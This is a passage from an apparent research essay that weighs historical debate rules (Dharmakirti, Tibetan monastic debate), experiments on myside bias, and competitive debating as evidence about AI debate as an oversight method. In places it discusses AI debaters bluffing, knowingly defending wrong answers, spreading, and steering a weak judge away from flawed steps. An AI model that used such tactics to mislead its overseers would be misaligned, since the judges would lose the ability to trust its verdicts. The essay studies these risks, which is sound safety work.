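Dharmakirti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, rejected the defence. If protecting the truth justified verbal tricks, he argued, it would also justify scratching an opponent, slapping him, attacking him with weapons or setting him on fire. He wanted debate to benefit other people, so he redefined victory. Under his definition, the person defending a thesis wins by explaining the truth, and the critic wins by pointing out a real fault and so removing a misunderstanding.

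Under Dharmakirti's rules, a debate could end without a winner. Sasaki describes a proponent who offers a correct proof and a critic who alleges a fault that isn't there. If the proponent fails to answer, nobody wins, because the critic was wrong but the proponent has left the misunderstanding in place. In AI training, this would mean rewarding neither debater when a bad objection goes unanswered, which would remove the reward for bluffing. The judge would also have to recognise that the objection was bad.

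Some Nyaya philosophers later partly accepted his view. Bhasarvajna still said that contentious debate was needed as a hedge against "savage animals, such as Buddhists", but he thought that a person free of passion should enter one only when provoked, and then for the benefit of others.

### Challenger and defender in Tibetan monasteries

Tibetan Buddhists inherited Dharmakirti's theory of debate and developed a livelier practice. In the theory, a proper opponent seeks the truth rather than just trying to refute a thesis (Nemoto 2013, *Who is a Proper Opponent*). Monasteries probably trained students through debate before the end of the twelfth century. Sakya Pandita, a leading scholar of the next generation, complained that these exercises did not qualify as proper debate (Hugon 2011, *Philosophical argumentation in the Tibetan Buddhist tradition*).

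Dreyfus (2003), in *Tibetan Monastic Education*, excerpts from his book *The Sound of Two Hands Clapping*, describes the practice from his own experience. He spent twelve years debating and was the first Westerner to earn the highest degree of *geshe*, the title monasteries award at the end of a monk's studies. The defender sits, puts forward a thesis and is responsible for its truth. The challenger stands and asks questions, which must be relevant and well formed, but he doesn't have to believe anything they imply. Asia Society's *Tibetan Buddhist Debate* compares offering a proof of one's own to making a promise. The challenger makes no such commitment and mostly draws implications from the defender's statements.

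The defender may answer a well-formed question in three ways. If the challenger says that all dogs are intelligent because they are primates, the defender replies "the reason is not established", since dogs are not primates. If the challenger says that all dogs are primates because they are mammals, he replies "there is no pervasion", since being a mammal doesn't make an animal a primate. Otherwise he says "I accept". The defender may reject a question as faulty if it is ambiguous or a trap, such as "Did you bring back the computer you stole?" But if he begins "What I really mean is...", the challenger tells him to give one of the three answers, or mocks him for starting a sermon.

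Dreyfus illustrates this with a debate about impermanence. The defender says that impermanent things are momentary and that a moment is brief. The challenger infers that things last only a short moment, and the defender accepts. The challenger then points to a mountain that has stood for millions of years. If the defender admits that it is older than a moment, the challenger argues that it must last for more than a moment. The defender may try to distinguish "being older than" from "lasting for more than". If that fails, the challenger repeats his original inference, which the defender can no longer accept. The defender must either deny the basic Buddhist doctrine that things are momentary or contradict his own definition by saying that being momentary does not mean lasting a short moment. If he chooses the second, the challenger announces that "the root thesis is finished".

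No referee is needed, because anyone can recognise a direct contradiction. Debaters would rather end with a contradiction than with the defender saying something ridiculous, since a true claim may also sound ridiculous. But a contradiction shows only that the defender's statements can't all be true. In the example, the defender loses while defending a classical Buddhist interpretation, and he might have escaped by denying a doctrine that both men believe.

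The result therefore depends heavily on the defender's skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that a defender with a true thesis answers carelessly 2% of the time. His chance of getting through 30 questions without a slip is 55%. If practice reduces his error rate to 0.2%, the chance rises to 94%. Practice would help a defender with a false thesis in a similar way, provided he could find consistent answers. That would probably be harder, because falsehoods tend to conflict with other things people know, so a defender with a true thesis should keep some advantage. The method requires a liar to keep his story consistent, but a very able liar may manage that.

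Monks treat monastic morality differently from other subjects of debate. They hold that neither observation nor reasoning can show what an action will lead to in a future life, so they rely on scripture and use discussion mainly to absorb it. This limit on debate is sensible if nobody present can check the answer.

### Training and display

Dreyfus is enthusiastic about the training. Debaters learn to concentrate, to break a complicated argument into simple steps, and to remember what each side has conceded. They also learn not to cite a teacher's opinion as proof, because that amounts to admitting they can't think for themselves. Spectators often learn something new too.

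He also writes frankly about the theatrical side of debate. The challenger starts in a low voice, bending forward respectfully and hiding his plan. Once the defender is trapped, the challenger stands tall, claps loudly and may start to taunt him. If the defender is slow to answer, the challenger chants for a reply, and in formal debates the whole audience joins in. Some monks enjoy humiliating people, and a clever nickname can stick for life. During his own examination at Sera monastery, the abbot joked about his answers and the assembly laughed. He retorted that those who were laughing should try to justify it. The crowd loved this, and he came out ahead without adding anything to his case.

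In twelve years Dreyfus saw some abuses, but he thought they were rare and most debates were honest. His teachers worried about pride and kept urging students to be open to correction. His judgement deserves weight because he watched far more debates than most outside observers, but he also succeeded in the training. In Tibet before 1959, a cohort might begin with several hundred students and end with ten or fifteen. Many of those who left might have described the training differently, as might the students who gave up pilpul.

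Liberman, a sociologist who had spent three years living at Tibetan monastic universities and filming debates, writes in *Sophistry In and As Its Course* (2008) that one cannot always tell where philosophy ends and sophistry begins. A judge who hears a fast argument only once would probably do no better.

### Rules that a weak judge can apply

Many of the Nyaya fouls are practical because a judge can call them without knowing the subject. Anyone can notice that a debater has fallen silent or changed his thesis, and the Tibetan contradiction is nearly as easy to spot. But an honest debater may commit these fouls through inexperience, and a dishonest one can learn to avoid them. Dharmakirti replaced the long list with a general standard much more closely tied to the truth, though it requires the judge to distinguish real faults from imaginary ones, and a weak judge needs the debaters' help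 to do that.

The traditions also differ on whether a debater may change course. Al-Ghazzali wanted him to be free to drop an argument for a better one. In the *Nyaya-sutra*, shifting to a new reason is a ground of defeat, and a Tibetan defender is held to his earlier answers. Al-Ghazzali's rule suits people who want to learn and so need to correct themselves, but the stricter rules are better for a contest in which one debater may be lying. In the debate about prime numbers, for example, Bob could trap Alice only because she couldn't revise her figures.

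Fixed roles make it clear who has to prove what, but they can favour the critic, who risks little by raising another doubt. The rule against arrogance in adab al-bahth partly remedied this, as did the limit that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put on the length of their AI critic's text.

Separate formats for seeking truth and seeking victory work only if people know which one they are in and have reason to follow its rules. A developer who trains AI debaters by rewarding them for winning the judge's verdict has chosen something close to jalpa, debate aimed at victory, even if the instructions describe a friendly search for the truth.

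Most of the surviving evidence about these devices consists of instructions, which do not show whether the devices worked. Cabezón (2008), in *Buddhist Narratives of the Great Debates*, observes that scholars have written little about what happened when Buddhists and their opponents debated face to face in classical India. He examines later Chinese and Tibetan accounts of famous debates as a literary form with its own conventions. *Clapping hands in sKyid grong* notes that the early Tibetan works on argument prescribe how people should debate rather than describe how they did.

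Samarqandi's method dominated its field for centuries, and Tibetan monks still debate in their courtyards. This suggests people found the rules workable and worth teaching, but it is weak evidence that the rules lead to truth, since schools also kept pilpul for generations while eminent rabbis complained that it rewarded falsehood. Al-Ghazzali and Dreyfus are better witnesses because both had debated at a high level. Al-Ghazzali thought contention became second nature, while Dreyfus mostly saw honest interest in ideas. Their institutions differed and were eight or nine centuries apart, so the rules are only one of many possible reasons for the disagreement.

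*Towards a Munāẓara-Inspired Ethical Argumentation and Debate Model*, by Sadek, Oruç and colleagues, presents a draft debating protocol based on the Islamic rules. The project may eventually provide a more direct test of those rules. Researchers could have equally skilled students debate questions with known answers, some under this protocol and others under ordinary rules, and count how often judges reached the right answer under each.

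## Psychological experiments on reasoning skill and bias

Al-Ghazzali thought that debating taught people to resist the truth, while Salanter thought that it could keep them from fooling themselves. Neither could measure what he described, but since the 1980s psychologists have measured at least part of it. They test people's intelligence, numerical skill or political knowledge, ask them to reason about something controversial, and check whether the high scorers treat the two sides more fairly.

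One-sidedness does less harm in a debater than in a judge. A debater who sees only one side of a question may still do the job well if the opponent sees the other, but nobody makes up for what a one-sided judge misses.

### More arguments, but for one side

Myside bias is the habit of finding, choosing and rating arguments in ways that favour what one already thinks. The Harvard psychologist David Perkins may have coined the term. In *Learning to reason* (2019), he published a report he had written in 1986 with help from Michael Farady and Barbara Bushey. The three also wrote a better-known chapter on this research in 1991.

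In one experiment, 20 high-school students took a short intelligence test and listed their thoughts on a public question, such as the funding of schools or a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers asked them to demonstrate good thinking, not to persuade anyone. On average, the students gave 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 for the other. Students with higher test scores tended to give more arguments for their own side, with a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For arguments on the other side, the correlation was −0.18, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size.

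Perkins found the same pattern in 99 college, graduate and law students, where intelligence had a correlation of 0.37 with arguments for their own side and −0.08 with arguments for the other. In a sample of 36 high-school students, neither correlation was significant, and he had no explanation for the difference. Another difficulty is that people gave only about one argument each for the other side on average, which may have left little variation for intelligence to explain.

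However, when an interviewer pressed the 20 students with general questions and asked for a quota of reasons, they came up with about five more arguments for the other side. Only three changed their minds. The more intelligent students were less likely to shift in either direction, and those who did shift tended to become more confident.

Perkins also tested students before and after courses that might have made them fairer. A high-school debate class taught 33 students for two semesters to prepare both sides of a question. The average number of arguments they gave for their own side rose from 2.7 to 3.7, while the number for the other side stayed at 0.5. A year at a prestigious law school made no significant difference to either number. But a four-week course that made students practise arguing against themselves raised their other-side arguments from 1.2 to 2.3. The debate students presumably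 could argue against themselves, since their matches required it, but they rarely did so when nobody had assigned them the other side.

### Does ability reduce the bias?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for a link between intelligence and myside bias in several studies of university students, published in 2007 and 2008. In one, they told students that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban, and only 51% were in favour. The accident figures were real figures for the Explorer. Students above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

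The two researchers also examined 15 beliefs that tend to suit the people who hold them, such as smokers' doubts about the dangers of second-hand smoke. The more able group did not show a smaller bias on any of them. University students vary less in ability than the general population, so the studies could have missed a modest effect.

Ability does help when people know that they have to set their opinions aside. If an experimenter tells students to assume that everything people smoke is healthy, and asks whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy, the more intelligent students are better at seeing that it does. Stanovich and West argue that intelligence helps people suppress a belief once they realise that they should, but doesn't make them realise it. Clear instructions may therefore help a judge more than high intelligence does.

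In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) repeatedly asked participants to be objective, but the instructions did little to reduce bias. They ran two experiments at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students, on gun control and affirmative action. A 17-question quiz measured how much each student knew about politics. The students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it. In a separate task, they chose eight arguments to read from a board of 16, each labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association.

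In Taber and Lodge's research, the most knowledgeable third of students took 70–75% of their arguments from groups that agreed with them. They also rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent longer reading opposing ones and used the extra time to think of objections. After they rated a balanced set of arguments on affirmative action, their attitudes were on average 27% more extreme than before. The least knowledgeable third mostly showed weaker effects or none, which Taber and Lodge attribute to a lack of knowledge and motivation to defend their attitudes rather than to greater fairness.

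Each third contained only about 20 students per issue in each experiment, so the estimated differences between them are imprecise. Knowing how Congress overrides a veto is also a different skill from reasoning well. Somebody who has thought about gun control for years may be right not to change their mind because of a paragraph from a lobby group. Taber and Lodge accept that this could be rational, but not once people distort whatever they read to fit their existing view.

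The knowledgeable students found objections to the arguments they disliked, as a debater should. They would have made poor judges, but two of them with opposite opinions might have exposed most of the weak arguments on both sides.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that skill makes bias worse comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). In the study, 1,111 American adults took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw one small table of results and had to say what it showed.

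In the neutral version, researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Judging whether the cream worked requires comparing proportions. Of the 298 people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not, so people who used it were more likely to get worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would wrongly suggest that the cream worked. One is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, and the other is to compare those 223 with the 107 non-users who got better. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the people who saw the skin-cream table, so that the right answer for that half was that the cream worked.

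In the political version, the same numbers described cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the headings were "decrease in crime" and "increase in crime". This version also came in two forms, one in which the figures were evidence for the ban and one in which they were evidence against it.

Across all four versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Liberal Democrats did better when the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when they showed the opposite. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people who got three numeracy questions right were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it went against it. For people who got seven right, the estimated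 gap was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues explain this as motivated reasoning by people protecting their standing in a political group. One person's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends over an unpopular opinion. Everybody tries the shortcut first and looks harder only if the answer is unwelcome. Of those who look harder, only the numerate ones find the right calculation.

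Numeracy did not make people noticeably worse at reading unwelcome results. The highly numerate did 21 to 32 points better than the less numerate when the correct answer suited them, and 3 to 11 points better when it didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The gap grew because numeracy clearly helped only when the answer was welcome. This is fairly good news for debate, because for any version of the gun table, one of two opposing numerate partisans has a reason to work out the percentages and can then show them to the judge.

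The evidence that the gap grows with skill is also weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. The estimated difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could plausibly be as small as 4 points.

### What later experiments found

Researchers then argued at length about whether the effect replicated. A guest post on Kahan's website (Cultural Cognition Project, 2017) questioned Ballarini and Sloman's early report that they had failed to find the effect while testing a way to reduce bias. Gelman (2018) reproduces Kahan's complaint that the participants in one replication were too few and too alike in ideology and numeracy to test his result. Kahan worried that people would discount his defence as self-serving, as his own theory would predict.

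The complaint about sample size was reasonable, but larger studies have not strengthened the case for the effect. Persson and colleagues recorded their plans before collecting data (preregistration) for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper, lists theirs among several studies that did not find the effect. It also reports that Stagnaro and colleagues designed a 2023 experiment to meet the objections to earlier replications and still did not find it.

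*Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims that people often confuse. Later studies have repeatedly confirmed the first, that people read a politically charged table less accurately than a neutral one. In a study of 1,015 people by Lind and colleagues, 69% were right when the correct answer fitted their beliefs and 51% when it did not. Most attempts to confirm the second claim, that numerate people are *more* biased, have failed, though a 2022 study by Strömbäck and colleagues may be an exception. Numeracy seems to help people read the table without changing how partisan they are. Stanovich and West had found something similar for intelligence.

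### Prior beliefs without a motive

Even where the pattern appears, it may not show that people are protecting a political identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that Democrats and Republicans also start with different beliefs about the facts, and that an unbiased person should take those beliefs into account.

Suppose one person thinks a claim is 80% likely and another thinks it is 20% likely. A source that is right two times out of three then tells them both that the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the first person should drop to 67% and the second to 11%. They still disagree, although both have revised their beliefs correctly. An experimenter who noticed only that the first person still thought the claim likely might call that motivated reasoning.

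To allow for this, Tappin and colleagues measured people's beliefs before and after giving them imperfect information about political questions, then compared the final beliefs with those that Bayes' rule required. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer, and there was little sign that analytic thinking magnified partisan bias.

Starting beliefs could also explain the gun-ban result. A person who expects the ban to fail, but whose first glance at the table suggests that it worked, has an honest reason to suspect a misreading and look again. Suppose, with invented figures, that people look again 80% of the time when the first answer surprises them and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that a numerate person who looks again finds the right answer 75% of the time, and a less numerate person 40%. The numerate person is then right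 60% of the time when the truth is what they expected and 15% when it isn't, a gap of 45 points. The less numerate person is right 32% and 8% of the time, a gap of 24 points. The invented figures were chosen to nearly match the gaps that Kahan and colleagues found. With these figures, the gap grows with skill even if skilled people are at least as willing as others to look again and want only the right answer.

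One of Kahan and colleagues' results fits this explanation. People of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban increased crime. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a gun ban not to work. In experiments published in 2021, Tappin and colleagues separated the effect of people's factual beliefs from that of their political identity. Political identity still affected how people judged the evidence, but its effect was no larger among more sophisticated people, while the effect of factual beliefs often was larger among them.

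The difference between a motive and an expectation matters for the remedy, though it may not matter much for a judge at first, since both lead to the same wrong verdict. Somebody who expected a different answer can be glad to learn the truth, but somebody who would lose friends over it has a reason to keep resisting.

Making the evidence easier to read seems to help. Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, again with proportions of 75% and 84%. Explaining how to calculate the percentages reduced the bias only slightly, but printing them in the table reduced it substantially. Baker and colleagues had earlier simplified the numbers, which had little effect because people still had to work out what to compare. An honest debater could work that out for the judge, but a dishonest one could present a different set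 of percentages just as clearly, and none of these experiments included an opponent who tried to do so.

### The argumentative theory

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and decide when to be persuaded, rather than to help a person find the truth alone. This would explain why people reason so one-sidedly. The theory predicts that people making arguments will look for ones that support a conclusion they have already reached, and won't try very hard, because a listener will soon raise any serious objection. It predicts that listeners will be more demanding, because accepting a bad argument can harm them.

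Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved logic problems and explained their answers. Later the researchers showed them some of their own answers and explanations as if another participant had written them. Many didn't notice, and more than half of those rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

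This result is encouraging for debate because the same people judged arguments better than they made them. But people have little at stake in a logic problem. Taber and Lodge's students also evaluated other people's arguments, and they did it badly, criticizing the ones they disliked and accepting the rest. The theory can explain this, since the students were thinking of replies as an opponent would. Still, it means people evaluate arguments well mainly when they have no strong opinion to defend. The evolutionary part of the theory is also much harder to test than the claim that people are better critics of others than of themselves.

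### Four cards and a group

The most impressive results for the theory come from groups working on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must name the cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

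Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because consonants can have even numbers too.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to 143 undergraduates in 1998. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% got it right. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups got it right.

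Discussion seems to have produced correct answers that no member had at the start. If 9% of students can solve the problem alone, only about 40% of groups that size would include a solver, which is too few to explain how many groups succeeded. This calculation is shaky, because the 9% is only three people. If the true rate was nearer 25%, about four in five groups would have included a solver, and solvers could have produced the results by usually convincing the others. Either way, the groups didn't simply follow the majority, which would nearly always have been wrong.

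The four-card problem has an unusually short proof. Once somebody asks what would happen if there were an A behind the 7, the others can see why the 7 must be turned over. In 1986, Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis described the conditions for this kind of persuasion. The group must share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. Members with the right answer must be able and willing to demonstrate it, and the others must know enough to recognise it. On questions of taste or policy, where no such demonstration is possible, the majority's opinion usually prevails. Discussion also tends to make the views of like-minded groups more extreme.

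The debate about prime numbers meets Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, since the judge only has to divide by 7. An obfuscated argument fails them, because the honest debater can't show where the error is. Many questions people would like to ask an AI system probably fall between these cases, with some parts that someone can demonstrate and others that require weighing evidence. The group experiments give good reason for optimism about the demonstrable parts, but very little reason for optimism about the rest.

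The students in these groups were also ordinary undergraduates who could change their minds without penalty. None of them was an expert in defending the wrong cards or earned anything by doing so. The experiments don't show whether 75% of groups would still have succeeded if a champion debater had argued for the 4.

### People with a stake and debaters with an assigned side

Perkins counted the arguments people produced, so his findings are about arguers. Taber and Lodge mostly measured how people chose and rated arguments, and Kahan and colleagues measured how people read evidence, so their findings apply more to judges. These researchers tested whether ability makes an individual fairer, but none of them had two skilled people argue in front of a third. Their results therefore do not settle whether the debater defending the truth keeps an advantage when both debaters become more able.

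The experimental results still count against the hope that very capable debaters would be fair-minded enough to point out the flaws in their own case. Intelligent people don't seem to do this more than others unless asked. Consultancy depends on the adviser doing this, whereas debate doesn't, which is a reason to expect a single clever adviser to be less useful than two who debate each other.

Applying these findings to AI debaters is risky because the people in the experiments mostly believed what they were saying. An AI system argues for the side an experimenter assigns it, and may represent the correct answer the whole time. People can also come to believe a side they were assigned, as competitive debaters sometimes do, but an AI debater need not do so to argue well.

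An AI debater that knowingly defends a wrong answer could be easier to correct than a biased person. It has no friends to lose by conceding, and in the 2018 design, which lets debaters choose their answers, it can switch to the right one as soon as lying no longer helps it win. It could also be more dangerous, because it can steer the judge away from the weakest step in its argument, which a biased person often hasn't noticed and may reveal by accident.

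Training also gives an AI debater something like a stake in the outcome. A debater rewarded only for winning gains nothing by checking a result that already favours its side, just as the numerate partisans had no reason to check a welcome first impression. Its opponent does gain by checking that result. Together, the two debaters have a reason to examine all the evidence, but the judge benefits only if the debater who finds an error can also demonstrate it.

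## Evidence from competitive debating

Unlike the psychologists' experiments, competitive debating has two skilled sides argue in front of a third person. The debaters often have years of practice, and organisers usually pair teams with similar records in the later rounds, which keeps the skill gap small. But tournaments have no set of correct answers to check the judges' decisions against, and their organisers don't want one.

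### How tournaments assign sides and choose winners

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) uses the British Parliamentary format. Each debate has four teams of two. Two teams argue for the motion as the Government, and two argue against it as the Opposition. Teams get their sides at random and learn the motion 15 minutes before the start, and they prepare without coaches or the internet. Each debater speaks for seven minutes, and the judges then rank the four teams.

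The ranking doesn't always show which side won. First place earns three points, second two, third one and fourth none. If the Government teams come first and fourth, and the Opposition teams second and third, each side gets three points, and the judges have given no verdict on the motion.

Policy debate, an American format, has a clearer winner. Two teams of two debate a resolution calling for federal action. The affirmative team usually proposes a plan, the negative team attacks it, and the judge votes for one team. Teams research the same resolution for a season and argue both sides of it, so a good team may win in the morning by defending a plan and in the afternoon by attacking a very similar one.

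WUDC treats its *Debating and Judging Manual* as the authority on British Parliamentary rules. The 2023 edition, which WUDC has since updated for the 2026 championship, requires judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news closely but has no specialist knowledge and no settled opinion on the motion. They should ignore anything else they know about the subject. They must give some credit to any argument that is not wildly implausible or contradictory, unless another team rebuts it. If the other teams ignore an argument, it keeps its full weight. A plausible falsehood can therefore help a team win even if the judge knows it is false.

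This is a fair way to run a contest, because otherwise the judges' opinions would make one side harder to argue. But a developer wants nearly the opposite from the judge in an AI debate, who should use every available check.

The senior judges who set motions also look for ones with reasonable arguments on both sides, according to Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele's *Self-Persuasion* (2021). If the Government won a motion 90% of the time, people would call it a bad motion. Tournaments therefore tend to leave out the questions on which the truth has the largest advantage, so even equal win rates for the two sides wouldn't show that skilled debaters can defend anything.

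### What arguing for a random side does to debaters

Salanter and the Maharal disagreed about whether arguing for false conclusions damages a person's judgement. Researchers can test part of this question in competitive debating because sides are drawn at random, so the debaters on each side of a motion should start with the same opinions, on average.

Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. They answered questions just before they spoke and again after the hour-long debate, before the judges announced the ranking.

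Some questions concerned facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. The researchers paid for accuracy with a lottery. If a debater answered *r*%, the chance of winning the prize was

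1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²

where *R* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. An answer of 80% gave a 96% chance of winning if the statement was true and a 36% chance if it was false. Under this formula, debaters do best by giving their honest estimate.

In another question, debaters estimated the probability that a Government team would come first in at least half of the *other* rooms debating the same motion. This measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one related to the motion.

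The two groups had the same beliefs about the facts before they knew the motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group leaned towards its own side, with a gap of 7.2 percentage points on the factual questions and 5.9 points on confidence in the case. Their donations did not clearly differ.

Both gaps remained after the debate. The factual gap fell to 5.1 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers repeated the confidence question only at the online competitions, where the gap was 6.9 points before the debate (5.9 across all competitions) and 7.9 points after, which is not a clear rise.

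Debaters learned some arguments from their opponents. At the online competitions, the average number they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But they were still more inclined to believe their own side, and most of the gap between the two sides' factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference, so they probably weren't just saying what suited their side.

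These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. Among debaters with more than the median years of experience, the factual gap before the debate was about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but experienced debaters were just as overconfident in their assigned case. The smaller factual gap fits Salanter's hope that a person can practise arguing without being misled by it. But experience was not randomly assigned, so it could also mean that people who are easily misled give up debating sooner.

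The judges knew about the bias. When the researchers asked them to predict the factual gap at the online competitions, they guessed 10.5 points, and the real figure was 7.8. Their answers about the facts were also slightly more accurate than the debaters', giving them a 69% chance of the prize compared with about 65%. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have had a 75% chance, so both groups seem to have been too sure of themselves about obscure facts.

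The online judges answered these questions only before the debates. Asking them again afterwards would have shown whether listening to skilled debaters made them more accurate, which is much closer to what supporters of AI debate need to know.

### Speed and unanswered arguments

In policy debate, judges normally treat an argument as conceded if the other team "drops" it, meaning they don't answer it. A team can take advantage of this rule by making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer, so many debaters learn to speak extremely fast, which is called "spreading" (a blend of "speed" and "reading").

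A single unanswered argument can decide a debate. The negative team might argue that the plan would wreck the economy and that an economic collapse would lead to nuclear war. If the affirmative team doesn't respond, the judge may have to weigh a nuclear war against whatever good the plan does, even if both steps are far-fetched. But a hasty answer can hurt the affirmative team more than silence. If it replies both that the plan would save the economy and that an economic collapse would *prevent* a nuclear war, the negative team can accept both claims and argue that the plan would cause the war by preventing the collapse.

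More arguments can go unanswered as both teams improve. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument takes 20 seconds to make and 40 seconds to answer. A team can then make 24 arguments in an eight-minute speech, and its opponents can answer 12 of them in a speech of the same length. If both teams learn to talk twice as fast, one makes 48 arguments and the other still answers half, but the number of dropped arguments doubles from 12 to 24. Good debaters can save time by answering similar arguments together, although their opponents will try to make arguments that are hard to group.

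Spreading differs from an obfuscated argument. A debater facing 48 arguments may know exactly what is wrong with each one but run out of time to say so. Even unlimited speaking time wouldn't help against an obfuscated argument, because the debater can't find the error.

Many people in debating dislike spreading. Ted Cruz, the US senator and a former national champion, called it "a pernicious disease". Others defend it. In The 3NR's *rostrum response* (2010), a coach answers a series of magazine articles attacking fast debate and mentions psychological research on speaking rates as evidence that fast debate is more educational. Defenders also say that speed lets debaters go into more depth than they could in front of an untrained judge. That may be true, but it depends on judges who have learned to follow them, and the judge in an AI debate is supposed to be the least capable party.

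Organisers have tried to curb fast speaking with new formats. Public forum debate began in the early 2000s, partly to slow speakers down by rewarding fewer, deeper arguments. Another format, Big Questions, required a conversational speed and tone from 2016. But in 2018 spreading, the practice of speaking very fast to fit in more arguments, was still standard in Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format that had adopted it from policy debate.

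WUDC deals with speed by telling judges that they can't be persuaded by something they can't understand, whether because of jargon, mumbling or talking too fast. Under its manual, the number of arguments doesn't matter in itself, but the persuasiveness of each argument depends on "the number of plausible reasons" for it, so a team can still gain by packing more reasons into fewer arguments. A word limit, like the one Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set for their AI critic, is easier to enforce.

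### Speaking order and agreement among judges

The order of speeches can also affect who wins. In policy debate, the affirmative team speaks first and last. The negative team gets two speeches in a row in the middle, totalling 13 minutes in the usual high-school format, and the next affirmative speaker has only five minutes to answer them. Teams argue both sides over a tournament, which makes the order fairer to them but doesn't help the judge of any single debate.

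In British Parliamentary debating, the last speaker belongs to the Opposition and may not introduce new arguments, because nobody could reply. The two teams that open the debate can respond to the later teams only by offering interruptions of up to 15 seconds, which the speaker may refuse. When a team had no chance to answer an argument, WUDC therefore asks judges to estimate how well the argument would have withstood a reply. This means judges must work out some of the replies themselves, without the debaters' preparation.

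The people who first compiled the WUDC manual hoped to make judges agree more often. They wrote that without shared written rules, judges relied on intuition and the habits of their own region, which made results "more inconsistent and random". Shared rules should make judging more consistent, but they don't make it more accurate. If a false claim goes unanswered, every judge who follows the rules perfectly will credit it, so their agreement isn't evidence that the claim is true.

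### Debates decided by the audience

In Oxford-style public debates, the audience often decides the winner. People vote before and after the speeches, and the side whose share of the vote rises more wins. This takes some account of what people already thought, though it can favour the less popular side. A side that starts with 20% of the audience can gain up to 80 percentage points, compared with at most 30 for a side that starts with 70%.

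Lu Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, used 118 of these debates to study whether content or style decides the vote. A model using only the debaters' style of language predicted the winner 66% of the time. Adding estimates of the strength of each side's arguments raised its accuracy to 74%, and winning sides tended to have the stronger arguments.

This is mildly encouraging, because audiences seem to respond to more than delivery. But the researchers had no independent measure of which arguments were good. Their model estimated an argument's strength partly from how debates turned out, so a misleading argument that reliably won votes from audiences like these would have counted as strong.

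Justine Zhang and colleagues had studied the same kind of debate a year earlier, in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*. They found that winners were more likely than losers to take up their opponents' points instead of just promoting their own. The debates apparently rewarded people for answering each other, as debate is supposed to, but that doesn't mean the winners' answers were true.

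### AI systems against experienced debaters

Early AI debating systems could not match professional debaters, but by 2024 newer ones were competitive in at least some tests. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a team of AI agents that debated ten people and earned similar or better ratings. The comparison was a little unfair to the people, because software transcribed their spoken speeches, and the verbal tics and transcription errors probably lowered their marks for language. In policy debate, where evidence matters more, Roush (2025) reports in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that expert coaches preferred the system's arguments, evidence and cases to those written by people.

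*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct contest, in which Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters. Five people rated each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score. With only 100 debates, its true win rate could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

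Llama generally scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity and confidence, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence. The raters' opinions tended to move towards whichever side they thought had won, whether a person or the model had argued for it. So if a skilled debater wins with a false case, some listeners will probably come to believe it.

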